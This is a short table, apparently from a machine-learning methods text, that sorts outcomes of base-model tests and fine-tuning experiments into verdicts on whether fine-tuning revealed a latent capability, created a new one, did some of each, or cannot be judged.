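| The base model succeeds within the stated number of attempts, clearly above guessing and with sound reasoning | Revealed, for that number of attempts |
| The base model fails, but fine-tuning restores facts that its data neither contained nor implied | Revealed |
| The base model fails under several prompts, the data supplied what it lacked, and a control without the skill learns it at similar cost | Created |
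| The base model fails and the data supplied what it lacked, but a well-tuned control needs far more compute | Mixed: pretraining laid the groundwork and fine-tuning added the rest |
| The base model solves some kinds of problem and never others | Mixed: judge each kind separately |
| The base model fails, and the training data is unknown or there is no suitable control | Cannot tell |
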